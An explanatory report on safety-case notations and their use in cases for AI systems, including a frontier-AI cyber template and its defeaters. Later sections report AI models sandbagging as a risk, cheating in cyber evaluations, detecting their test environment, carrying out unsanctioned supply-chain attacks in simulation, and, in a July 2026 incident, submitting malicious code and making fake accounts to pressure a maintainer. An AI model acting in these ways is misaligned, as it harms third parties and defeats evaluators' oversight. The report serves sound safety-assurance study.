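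The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case began with the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and their work became documenting that belief. When BAE Systems handed over the results, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and about 30 per cent were unclassified. In effect, they had assumed their top claim. A check for circular links in the diagram would not have caught this, because no node stated the assumption.

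The 30 years of flying were also weaker evidence than they seemed. An aircraft with a rare but deadly fire hazard could easily fly for decades before the conditions for a fire coincided, so the record did little to distinguish a safe design from a dangerous one. A reviewer might have noticed this by asking what the record would look like if the hazard existed.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written by people who know and operate the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start from the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby defend aircraft certification in a similar way after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, arguing that such methods cannot work "outside a genuine safety culture". This is probably true. But if people credit the method for every success and blame the culture whenever it fails, no accident could count against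 the method. Defenders would need to show that organisations with similar cultures do better with safety cases than without them.

Practitioners' opinions cannot settle that question either, because they don't show how many faults a review method misses. In the interviews by Diemert and colleagues, the most common ways experienced practitioners gained confidence in a case were peer review, searching for defeaters and working through checklists.

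### Language models as reviewers

If reviewers find different faults, a cheap extra reviewer would be useful. Yu and colleagues asked four language models from 2024 and 2025 to review four GSN cases, using Kelly's four stages as criteria. They varied the instructions and ran each prompt five times, which produced 960 reviews. Detailed instructions made the reviews far more informative. In a case for a pump that gives patients pain relief, for example, DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" as unsupported, though a program that lists unsupported claims would have found it too.

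The models also referred to parts of the diagram that did not exist and missed some duplicate labels they were told to list. They gave the cases similar ratings on average but rarely agreed on particular ratings. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Yu and colleagues had no list of the true faults, so one of the co-authors rated how informative, coherent and useful the reviews were. These ratings measure whether a review reads well to an expert, but not what share of the faults it found.

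Human experts have trouble agreeing as well. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed 171 defeaters that a language model produced for two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. Two experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it explained what was wrong, where, and why. For the cruise control, they gave the same "why" score to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56 per cent. Chance alone would have produced 57 per cent agreement, because both experts gave most defeaters the top score. Across both cases and all three questions, their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 on the same kind of scale.

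Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on the defeaters that the experts had scored alike. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The program could help a team sort through hundreds of machine-written objections. But it learned to predict experts' scores, and an objection can be specific and well explained but still wrong, so someone still has to check whether the collider has the weakness described.

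Graydon and Lehman surveyed 14 earlier works on language models and assurance arguments, and found no evidence that the models' abilities extend to full safety arguments. In one study, a model produced complete matches for more than half of the defeaters that people had written for an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. The examples in such studies came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating its training data. Most of the examples were also small and academic. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing the models with the cheaper alternative of giving human reviewers a checklist of common defeaters.

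Language models have improved greatly since these experiments and may no longer invent diagram parts, but the flaws in the studies' design remain. A fairer test would plant known faults in confidential cases that no model has seen, then count the faults found by a model, by people with a checklist, and by both together. It should also count false alarms, since an engineer has to spend time on each one.

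Even if a model could find every planted fault, it might still be the wrong choice to write a case. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), Bloomfield asks whether people produce good cases despite the struggle of writing them or because of it. If engineers come to understand their system through that struggle, having a model write the first draft would remove much of the benefit, and a team would do better to write the case itself and have the model look for faults in it.

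## Choosing between CAE and other notations

Many published safety arguments, including the four cases that Yu and colleagues gave to language models, use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) instead of CAE. GSN dates from the early 1990s. Like CAE, it puts a claim at the top, with the reasoning beneath it and the evidence at the bottom. Rushby judges that the two notations differ "more in matters of emphasis and style than fundamentals".

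This table uses the current rules for GSN, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The standard is by the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British network of safety engineers.

| CAE | GSN | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim (ellipse) | Goal (rectangle) | Only the name and shape |
| Argument (rounded box) | Strategy (parallelogram) | A strategy often just names the approach |
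| Evidence (rectangle) | Solution (circle) | A solution links to a goal, never to a strategy |
| Side claim with support | Goal | It looks like any other sub-claim |
| Side claim without support | Assumption (oval marked A) | It also covers everything further down |
| Warrant in the argument node | Justification (oval marked J) | It covers only the node it explains |
| Context in the narrative | Context (box with rounded ends) | It appears in the diagram |

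People who know only one of the notations can misread diagrams in the other, because a plain rectangle represents evidence in CAE and a claim in GSN.

### One step in both notations

One step in the protection system case goes from the test rig to the plant. In CAE it looks like this:

CAE draws a claim as an ellipse and the argument supporting it as a rounded box. For example, the top claim might be that a system in a plant fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, at 99% confidence. The supporting argument is a substitution: the system will perform in the plant as it does on the test rig. This argument rests on a sub-claim that the system meets the same failure limit on the rig, also at 99% confidence, and a side claim that the rig represents the plant.

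(The narrative behind the top node defines "demand".)
```

And this is the same step in GSN:

```
GOAL G1 (rectangle)
In the plant, the system fails on at most 1 in 1,000
demands, at 99% confidence.
      |
      |--> CONTEXT C1: A demand is an event, real or
      |    simulated, that requires a shutdown.
      v
STRATEGY S1 (parallelogram)
Argument from tests on the rig.
      |
      |--> JUSTIFICATION J1: The system will perform in the
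      |    plant as it does on a rig that represents it.
      v
GOAL G2      On the rig, the system fails on at most 1 in
             1,000 demands, at 99% confidence.
GOAL G3      The rig represents the plant.
```

The warrant has moved from the argument node to the justification. In GSN, both the strategy and the justification are optional, so a writer could link G1 directly to G2 and G3 and still follow the rules. Rushby objects that readers then have to supply the missing reasoning, and may not all supply the same one. CAE has a similar shortcut, but the CAE blocks rule it out.

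The side claim has become an ordinary goal, G3, because other claims in the case support it. An assumption node would be wrong, since assumption nodes in GSN are for statements that the writer deliberately leaves unsupported. But G3 now looks just like G2, so the diagram no longer shows that G3 is the condition for the whole step.

In CAE, arrows point up from the support to the claim, while in GSN they point down from the claim to its support. GSN uses a solid arrowhead for support and a hollow one for context.

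C1 applies to G1 and everything beneath it. If C1 defined a demand as a real event in the plant, it would contradict G2, where the demands are simulated. A writer who adds context near the top of a GSN diagram therefore has to check it against every goal below it.

The notations differ more in how they connect evidence to a claim. In the protection system case, matching checksums support the claim that the rig runs the same software as the plant. A CAE block has an argument node between the two, and can have a side claim that the checksums also cover the settings. GSN does not allow a strategy there, so the writer has to explain the checksums in a justification beside the goal, add a goal about the settings, or attach a separate confidence argument to the link. All of these work but are easy to omit, and Assurance 2.0 expects most of the doubt to be in this kind of step.

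### What each notation's users like about it

Rushby finds that CAE puts more emphasis than GSN on justifying each step, often in long text attached to the node, while a GSN diagram can convey the overall thrust of an argument by itself. The main reason to prefer CAE's sparser diagrams is Bloomfield and Bishop's argument that narrative is needed because context is often too rich for boxes and arrows.

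GSN was developed in response to safety cases that relied almost entirely on narrative text, which was often unclear and poorly structured, according to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation*. GSN puts context in the diagram, so a reviewer can see the scope of a claim without opening another document.

This visibility has drawbacks. In the control system example that Rushby revised, 8 of the 22 nodes are contexts, assumptions or justifications. He thinks that they obscure the argument, and that links to definitions would work in place of context nodes. People also disagree about what a context node means, and Rushby reports three readings that Graydon found for one labelled "Control System Definition". It could be a claim that the real system matches the definition, additional information about the system, or just an explanation of a term. The first reading needs evidence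 but the last does not, so a writer and a reviewer who read the node differently could leave a claim unsupported without noticing.

GSN also has a free public standard that its users maintain. They published the first version in 2011 and the current, third version in 2021. The third version added a way to draw challenges to an argument, so a team can record defeaters without switching to CAE. Adelard, which defines CAE in its own guidance, contributed to the GSN standard.

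#### Patterns

A GSN pattern is a reusable argument with blanks. For example, a pattern for hazards might have the goal "{System} is safe" above a goal "{Hazard} is adequately controlled", with a symbol on the link meaning "repeat for each hazard". The writer fills in the names and adds the evidence. Researchers at York and elsewhere have published many patterns, including a set for software safety.

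CAE's closest equivalent to a GSN pattern is the block, but each block covers only one step of an argument. Adelard has also published longer templates, for example for weapons and explosives. Rushby values all such outlines but points out that it is much easier to state the conditions for using a single step than for using a whole argument. A team that fills in a pattern without checking its conditions may end up with an argument that doesn't fit its system. Under the GSN standard, pattern authors should therefore describe when each pattern applies and what work remains after using it.

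### Dividing a large case into modules

One person can't write and maintain the case for a whole power station. The supplier of a relay might write one part and the station's engineers another, and each needs to rely on the other's claims without studying all the details.

GSN provides "away goals" for this. An away goal repeats a goal from another module word for word and names the module that contains its support. The station's engineers could use one for "the relay fails on at most 1 in 10,000 operations" and leave the evidence in the supplier's module. If the supplier later withdraws the claim, the engineers can find every place that relied on it.

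Rushby complains that descriptions of CAE leave modularity to the software tools, which may each handle it differently and so make cases harder to exchange. In 2015 he was also dissatisfied with GSN, partly because its standard did not explain how names work across modules. The 2021 version fixes this by giving each module its own set of names.

His other concern, that both sides must understand a shared claim the same way, is harder to fix. Under the current standard, an author who uses an away goal asserts that its context is consistent with their own. If the relay module assumes a temperature below 40°C and the relay cabinet reaches 50°C, the link will still look correct in the diagram, so someone has to compare the assumptions on both sides.

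### What ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 requires

The international standard for the structure of assurance cases does not require any particular notation. Its current edition is the second part of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). A conforming case has three parts:

1. The main part contains the top claim and the argument for it. The case is incomplete if any argument in this part is still a placeholder.
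2. The evidence part contains the items of evidence. Each item needs a scope, an account of its uncertainty and a list of its assumptions. For the protection system's test log, the scope would include the software version on the rig.
3. The report part introduces the case in prose and provides an index to the argument and evidence.

The writer also has to show how the case maps onto this structure and keep records showing that the requirements were met. An annex compares the standard's terms with those of CAE and GSN, which should make the mapping easier. Another rule calls for a mechanism to help ensure that each term has one clear meaning. This could prevent faults like the double meaning of "bank" in the Desert Bank example.

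The standard defines an assurance case as having a "convincing and sound argument", and an argument as sound only if it is valid and all its premises are true. Taken literally, this would exclude every case with an inductive step. But the standard also allows for uncertainty in inferences and evidence, and it sets no requirements for the quality of the contents. A case arguing that the press is safe because it is blue, with a photograph as evidence, could have the right structure. Conforming to the standard therefore makes a case easier to read and compare, but doesn't give readers a reason to believe its claims.

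Writers should also check which edition of the vocabulary they are using. The 2022 text refers to clause 3.1.4 of the 2019 vocabulary for the definition of a claim, but the revised first part, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), puts the definition in clause 3.1.10.

### Software tools and SACM

Adelard says its commercial program ASCE supports Assurance 2.0, the third version of GSN and modular GSN. The program checks diagrams against the rules of the notation, links nodes to source documents and shows what has changed in them. It can export a case to Word, PDF or a web page. In 2015, Rushby noted that ASCE itself did not seem to interpret the arguments.

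A tool may also support only part of a notation. According to its developer's *Standard support*, the GSN drawing tool gsn2x covers the core notation fully and modules only partly, and there are no plans to support patterns. A team that chooses GSN for its patterns should check that a tool supports them before choosing it.

If the relay's supplier uses GSN in one tool and the station's engineers use CAE in another, they need a common file format, which the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) provides. A metamodel defines the kinds of element and link that a model may contain, in a form that software can process. The Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards consortium, maintains SACM, which Adelard and the University of York helped to write. SACM can also represent a claim that challenges another claim and record in detail where evidence came from.

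A translation through SACM may still lose something. OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, a draft annex for SACM 2.4, maps a GSN justification to a claim that needs no support. CAE's optional hexagon for background information becomes a comment, a constraint or another general-purpose element. The annex has no separate element for a CAE side claim, so a tool would probably export it as an ordinary sub-claim. Before relying on SACM, the two companies should send a small case in both directions and compare the result with the original.

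### When plain text is enough

A diagram is not always worth drawing. *Tool support for assurance case development* (2022) describes such diagrams as "a visual index" to the reasoning and evidence, and a short document hardly needs one. Rushby shows that a CAE block is equivalent to a few lines of text under fixed headings for the claim, assumptions, premises and justification. He also questions how well diagrams scale and whether they help people evaluate large cases.

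The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) gives several reasons for preferring diagrams: not everyone can write clearly, readers may need several attempts to understand a passage, and cross-references interrupt the argument. Headings and numbered claims solve much of the first two problems, but not the third. The protection system case listed only nine claims, yet two of its steps referred to Claim 5 near the bottom. A diagram could have shown both links directly.

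Structured text is enough for a case of a page or two in which few claims support more than one step. It also suits an early draft, when the claims change daily and redrawing a diagram would waste time. Ordinary paragraphs are riskier, because a writer can use "therefore" to skip a step without the reader noticing.

### How to choose

The choice of notation depends first on what the regulator expects. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, accepts any notation, or none. Other authorities may prescribe the contents of a case. In railway signalling, for example, the European standard EN 50129 sets out six parts, including a quality management report. A CAE or GSN diagram could support the technical part but could not replace the other five.

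If the regulator leaves the choice open, the experience of the people involved usually matters more than the differences between the notations. This includes the experience of the reviewers and of whoever will maintain the case in ten years. A team that already has good GSN cases would gain little by redrawing them in CAE. It could still adopt the most useful habit from the CAE blocks, which is writing a justification for every step.

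A new team's choice depends on what makes its case difficult. If the system has many similar hazards and several suppliers, GSN's patterns and modules will save work, as long as the team's tool supports them. CAE with blocks is better if the case depends on unfamiliar reasoning, such as an argument that results from a new kind of test apply to real use, because every step has a place for its warrant and conditions. If the team still can't decide, it can draw its most doubtful step in both notations, give each version to different reviewers and see which group finds more faults.

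## CAE in cases for AI systems

Nobody writes down what a machine-learning system should do in every situation. To make one that recognises pedestrians, developers collect pictures, label the people in them and run a training program that adjusts millions of numbers until the answers are mostly right. The trained network has no equivalent of the wiring drawing that engineers can compare with press 7. A case for such a system therefore has to rest largely on test results and on reasons to think those results will hold in use.

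### An autonomous vehicle with a safety monitor

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their outline vehicle case for TIGARS, a British and Japanese research project that published its results in 2020. The top claim is that the vehicle meets its key properties. Beneath it, the case covers how much trust the vehicle needs, whether it deserves that trust when it enters service, and whether it will still deserve it after the roads, the threats and its own software have changed. Because the case splits by architecture before property, each learned component needs claims that its required behaviour is defined and valid, that it behaves that way when deployed, and that it will continue to do so.

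The last two are difficult to support with evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that the best available methods of verifying and testing learned components were not mature enough to support claims about behaviour. One method they examined can prove pointwise robustness, which means that no small change to a particular picture would alter the network's output. The proof is exact, but it covers only the pictures the engineers chose and small changes to them, so it does not cover unusual cases such as a child in a dinosaur costume.

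They thought researchers could in principle find provable safety properties for some learned components, such as route planners, but that vision might be inherently impossible to verify against the properties that matter. Ordinary static analysis remains useful for the code around the network, because a mistake in a software library can affect the network's accuracy.

They could not establish enough trust in the learned component, so they looked for a design that requires less trust in it. A safety monitor is a simpler system that detects when the vehicle is close to danger and starts a recovery action, such as braking. It can check for bad weather, signs of stress in the network's internal state, or output commands outside set limits.

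A monitor is feasible only if engineers can describe a safe and useful region of operation in terms simpler than the network. On a closed site, "under 10 km/h with nothing within five metres ahead" might be enough. On a motorway, the same rule would stop the vehicle from driving at all. The monitor must also detect when the vehicle is leaving the region, and do so early enough for the recovery to work.

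The case then depends on the claim that the monitor catches the network's mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 error in 100. The vehicle then has an unhandled error once in 100,000 hours. But if half the errors happen in fog, and the monitor misses half of those, the vehicle has an unhandled error about once in 3,900 hours. A writer who tests the monitor only in clear weather would underestimate the rate of unhandled errors by a factor of about 25.

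### Templates for learned components

A year later Adelard turned this work into a set of templates for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. *Safety case templates for autonomous systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) covers safety requirements, hazard analysis, the monitor, a learned sensor, and changes to the system over time. The templates are meant to fall between a legal template for a will, which needs only the names filled in, and a blank document template, which leaves all the thinking to the user. The aim was a scaffold with enough discussion for engineers to adapt it.

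The most widely reused fragment replaces the claim that an object has a property with the claim that it meets a set of requirements. The side claim is that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid, so that meeting them amounts to having the property. This side claim is routine for a relay, but it is the hardest claim in the case for a pedestrian detector, because developers turn to machine learning when they cannot write complete requirements for what a pedestrian looks like.

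In the sensor template, confidence comes from real and simulated trials and from how the developers built the component, including whether their data was adequate. Another pattern starts with a claim held at some level of confidence, lists the defeaters, and uses a "confidence calculation" to revise that level. The 2021 report says that this calculation is still a research topic and that in many situations engineers will simply judge whether any significant doubt remains. Adelard held two workshops where defence staff and specialists from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters.

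*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, also from 2021, puts more of the case into a calculation. The method divides all possible inputs into small cells. If pᵢ is the probability that an input in real use falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the component misclassifies an input from that cell, the overall probability of error is

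λ = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … + pₙλₙ

This invented example for a pedestrian detector has three coarse cells in place of a vast number of small ones:

| Conditions | Share of pictures | Errors per 10,000 pictures | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rain | 9% | 10 | 0.9 |
| Fog | 1% | 200 | 2.0 |
| All | 100% | | 3.8 |

Fog makes up 1 per cent of the pictures but causes more than half the errors. If the vehicle moves to a town where fog makes up 5 per cent and clear weather correspondingly less, the total rises to about 11.8. The calculation block makes this easy to see because the shares are sub-claims that need their own evidence. With real pictures there are far too many cells to test them all, so the engineers must also justify estimating the untested cells from the tested ones.

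### A template for general-purpose models

A pedestrian detector performs a single task, but a large language model can answer questions, write software or attack a computer network, depending on what a user asks for. Nobody can list its uses in advance, so developers of the most capable models began with narrower cases, each about one kind of harm.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues give the most detailed CAE example, which concerns cyberattacks. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). The example is an inability argument: the model is safe to release because it could not give attackers significant help even without safeguards. They distinguish this from a control argument, in which safeguards prevent a capable model from causing harm, and a trustworthiness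 argument, in which the model could cause harm but reliably does not.

In outline, with simplified wording, one branch of the template runs as follows:

```
C1.1 Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
  C2.2 Deploying it poses no risk of novel kinds of attack.
  C2.1 The model would not give attackers significant help with
       conventional attacks, even without safeguards.
    C3.1 It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level
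         of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical
         national infrastructure.
      C4.1 It stays below the threshold on tasks about
           finding weaknesses.
      C4.2 It stays below the threshold on tasks about
           exploiting them.
        C6.1 It stays below the threshold in automated tests
             with human oversight.
          C7.1 In those tests it did not score above the
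               apprentice baseline.
```

SIDE CLAIMS
C2.x Conventional and novel attacks cover every attack.
C3.x These are the right risk models.
C4.x The tasks and thresholds are adequate.
C6.x These kinds of test cover the risk.
C7.x The tests drew out the model's full ability.
```

#### From the top claim to the risk models

Goemans and colleagues first separate conventional attacks from novel ones, which resemble nothing seen before. Developers can list and test for conventional attacks, but they can only watch for novel ones after release. The evidence for C2.2 is therefore a monitoring system, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

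That evidence supports a weaker claim than C2.2. A fire brigade limits the damage from fires, but having one does not show that there is no risk of fire. The developers could claim instead that they would detect and stop a novel attack before it did more than a stated amount of harm. The template lists two reasons to doubt even this weaker claim: the harm might come faster than the response, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product that makes money.

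For conventional attacks, each risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In C3.1, the attacker is a technical non-expert, the method is finding and exploiting weaknesses, and the target is critical national infrastructure. Developers evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated ability, reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.

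This reasoning is doubtful for a tool. A model might not help a beginner, who cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones, but still save an expert weeks of work. Goemans and colleagues say that later work should cover attacks that become larger or more frequent, and models that act on their own.

#### From the risk models to the tests

Testing C3.1 on a real power station would be unethical, so the writer uses proxy tasks instead. These are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. They are easy to mark because the solver either retrieves the string or does not.

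To support C4.x, the claim that the tasks and thresholds are adequate, evaluators must show that performance on the tasks predicts success in real attacks and that the thresholds match what real people can do. Ideally, they would ask non-experts and apprentices to attempt the same tasks with only an internet search, although study volunteers may not try as hard as criminals.

Evaluators whose employer wants to release a model might choose tasks on which it does badly. Another defeater in the template is that scores on separate tasks may miss what a model can do when it combines skills. This is a specific reason to doubt the writer's assumption, made without evidence, that tasks and thresholds are the only aspects that matter. For example, a model could fall just short of the thresholds for finding weaknesses and for exploiting them, yet still do real damage by trying many combinations.

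C7.1 has a smaller fault that a reviewer could find by reading the claims alone. C3.1 rules out help that raises a non-expert to apprentice level, but C7.1 requires only that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline. A model that scored exactly at the baseline would satisfy C7.1 while giving apprentice-level help. C7.1 should require a score below the baseline by a stated margin, which would also allow for errors in measuring the baseline.

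#### From the test scores to the model's real ability

A low score might mean that the model cannot do the tasks or that the evaluators failed to get its best performance. C7.x rules out the second explanation by dividing it into two possibilities: the evaluators did not try hard enough, or the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to guard against lack of effort by improving the instructions, giving the model tools such as a web browser, and fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of the task). When considering the most dangerous attackers, evaluators should continue this work until it brings little further gain. A government's hackers may still do better by training the model on a private collection of software weaknesses, so the thresholds should allow for that.

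In 2026, AISI reported that allowing models more computing power in a test changes both their measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. An evaluator who caps the computing budget measures only what the model can do within that budget, and an attacker with more money could exceed it. C7.x should therefore state a budget and explain why attackers would not exceed it.

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be able to sandbag. They suggested fine-tuning as a check, since it would be hard for a model to hide an ability while training rewards its use. They also listed ways the check could fail.

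### How confident could anyone be in the template?

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0 to this template. It expands the branch about novel attacks with hypothetical details. One claim is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim rests on sub-claims about detecting the attack, revising the case and shutting the model down, with a side claim that the three activities follow each other without delay.

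For illustration, the study gives the sub-claims confidences of 60, 90 and 80 per cent. Even if every side claim were certain, the product would be 43 per cent, and the sum-of-doubts bound would guarantee only 30. Working backwards, the study found that 95 per cent confidence in this small fragment requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of its seven components, since

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952

The study concludes that it would be very challenging to reach 99.3 per cent confidence that executives would shut down a profitable product within a day. If anything, this seems understated, since nobody is likely to be that sure.

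Another expanded step supports the claim that a novel AI-enabled attack would cause no more than $1 billion of harm in seven days. The evidence is that no past novel attack has exceeded that amount in the seven days after its detection. This step substitutes attacks by people for attacks with AI, so the writer has to explain in the side claim why their speed and scale would not differ. The study offers the step only as an illustration, but a writer short of data might well be tempted to use it in a real case.

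The study also found circular reasoning about unknown attacks. Because nobody can foresee them, the case relies on monitoring. Monitoring leaves some doubt, and accepting that doubt requires an estimate of the risk, which itself depends on how harmful the unforeseen attacks would be. The study suggests arguing for resilience instead, so that the case depends less on predicting each attack and more on limiting the harm from any of them.

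#### A panel of fifty language models

The study used the Delphi method to estimate how likely the template's defeaters were to hold. In this method, experts give estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. All 50 experts were copies of one language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final estimate gave more weight to experts whose answers changed least.

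The panel's averages over ten repetitions were:

| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data sets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives against shutdowns | 67% |
| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% |
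| Evaluators have limited sight of model enhancements | 62% |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% |

If the 73 per cent is right, the chance that no defeater holds is at most 27 per cent, however the eight are related. In the study, developers are expected to deal with most of the defeaters before relying on a case, so this limit applies to the template alone, not to a finished case.

The figures deserve little trust, though. They varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points between repetitions, which the study counts in the method's favour. But 50 copies of one model share the same training, so their answers are not independent and their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right. Some of the defeaters are also worded in the table so that no observation could settle them. "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" is true if "may" means that it is possible, so the 69 per cent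 must measure something else, which is not stated.

The study tested the panel on 100 questions with known answers from the forecasting website Metaculus. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. It also gave less extreme answers. A forecaster who always quotes the average rate can be well calibrated but unhelpful. Similarly, a panel that rates seven different doubts between 62 and 73 per cent gives a developer little help in deciding which to tackle first.

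### What happened to the inability claim

An inability claim goes out of date as models improve. AISI tracks this improvement with a time horizon, which is how long human experts take on the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate, at 80 per cent reliability, was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the projections. On the February estimate, a developer whose model's horizon was a quarter of some dangerous level would have expected a successor to reach that level after two doublings, in under ten months.

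In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts recorded by AISI, which then built harder networks. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised the hardest of these, Zero Energy, in every completed run without human help. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

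GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. By the reasoning used for the reactor tests, that supports a success rate of at least 78 per cent on this network, at 95 per cent confidence. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Thesis9 cautions that the evaluators had switched off the safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

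The missing safeguards do not weaken the result as evidence against the template, because C2.1 is about the model without safeguards. The absent defenders matter more. C2.1 covers every realistic setting, however, so one is enough to refute it, and plenty of companies have nobody watching their networks at night. Criminals can also give themselves a head start by stealing a password. This is how the template's claims stand for the two Astra models:

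| Claim | State after the test |
|---|---|
| C2.1: no significant help with conventional attacks | False |
| C3.1: no apprentice-level help against infrastructure | Very probably false, though the test network imitated a company |
| C4.1 and C4.2: below the thresholds on proxy tasks | Very probably false, since the tasks are much easier |
| C7.x: the tests drew out the model's full ability | No longer needed |
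| C2.2: no risk of novel attacks | Not tested |
| C1.1: no unacceptable cyber risk | Unsupported |

C7.x is no longer needed because a failed test shows inability only if the evaluators tried hard enough, whereas a success counts as evidence of ability regardless of their effort. Evaluators do need to check that the model solved the task as intended. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a captured flag is not always evidence of a break-in.

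C1.1 is unsupported rather than false, because safeguards might still keep the risk acceptable. For weaker models, failing Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network, is no evidence that a model is less capable than an apprentice. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Sol could solve 17 per cent of the "Hard" challenges in a separate test on real software and hardware.

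In Irregular's results, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, but neither model solved any "Elite" ones. A writer could still make the narrower claim that Astra was unable to solve Elite challenges, if the top claim were narrowed to match. That claim would not cover the many ordinary systems that an attacker could reach without elite skill.

### What a revised case has to rest on

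OpenAI announced before the release of Astra that it could not rule out "Critical" capability, the level at which a model can, for example, develop working attacks on many hardened real systems without human intervention. The company said that it had scaled up the testing of its safeguards and security controls. This amounts to replacing the inability argument with a control argument. A revised outline might have these four claims beneath C1.1:

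```
R1 Attackers cannot get harmful help through the public
   service.
R2 Nobody can obtain the model without its safeguards.
R3 The model does not attack anyone on its own initiative.
R4 Defenders can limit the damage from attacks that still
   get through.
```

SIDE CLAIM
These are the only routes to serious harm, and the remaining
risks are acceptable when added together.
```

The most obvious evidence for R1 is a refusal rate. SecurityWeek reports OpenAI's finding that Astra declines 91.5 per cent of cyber-related jailbreak attempts (attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards), up from 59 per cent for Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be

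1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51

A persistent attacker would thus have a better than even chance of succeeding after eight tries, and a 90 per cent chance after 26. R1 therefore needs a sub-claim that the company notices repeated attempts and closes the account in time. The attempts may also not be independent, which could help the attacker, because one trick may work on every request. In February 2026, AISI published an automated method for generating such universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

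R2 covers thieves, careless staff and the outside organisations that test the model with its safeguards off. It is false for a model whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers that training produced), because anyone can then remove the safeguards and nobody can take the model offline. AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, though it said the gap might change. A developer of open models who relies on an inability argument today may have only months before that argument fails, and cannot rely on R1 instead.

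R4 is about the rest of the world, so the developer cannot support it alone. The case needs evidence from the people who run hospitals, banks and power grids. After the December result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). That warning is a reason to treat R4 as an open question rather than assume it.

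### Does behaviour in tests match behaviour in use?

R3 needs different evidence from the other claims because it concerns what the model tends to do, not what it can do. The evidence so far is mixed. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra showed far less tendency than Sol to bypass safety restrictions. In September 2026, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (which reach a victim through software it relies on) in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models did. Both findings could be accurate, since the tests differed. A writer who cites either one needs to explain why that test predicts behaviour in use.

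The reactor case took the same step from the test rig to the plant, but its software could not detect that it was on a rig and behave differently. A language model may be able to detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

In April 2026, AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sealed test environment with countermeasures against snooping. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

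#### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access deliberately switched on and the cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm followed.

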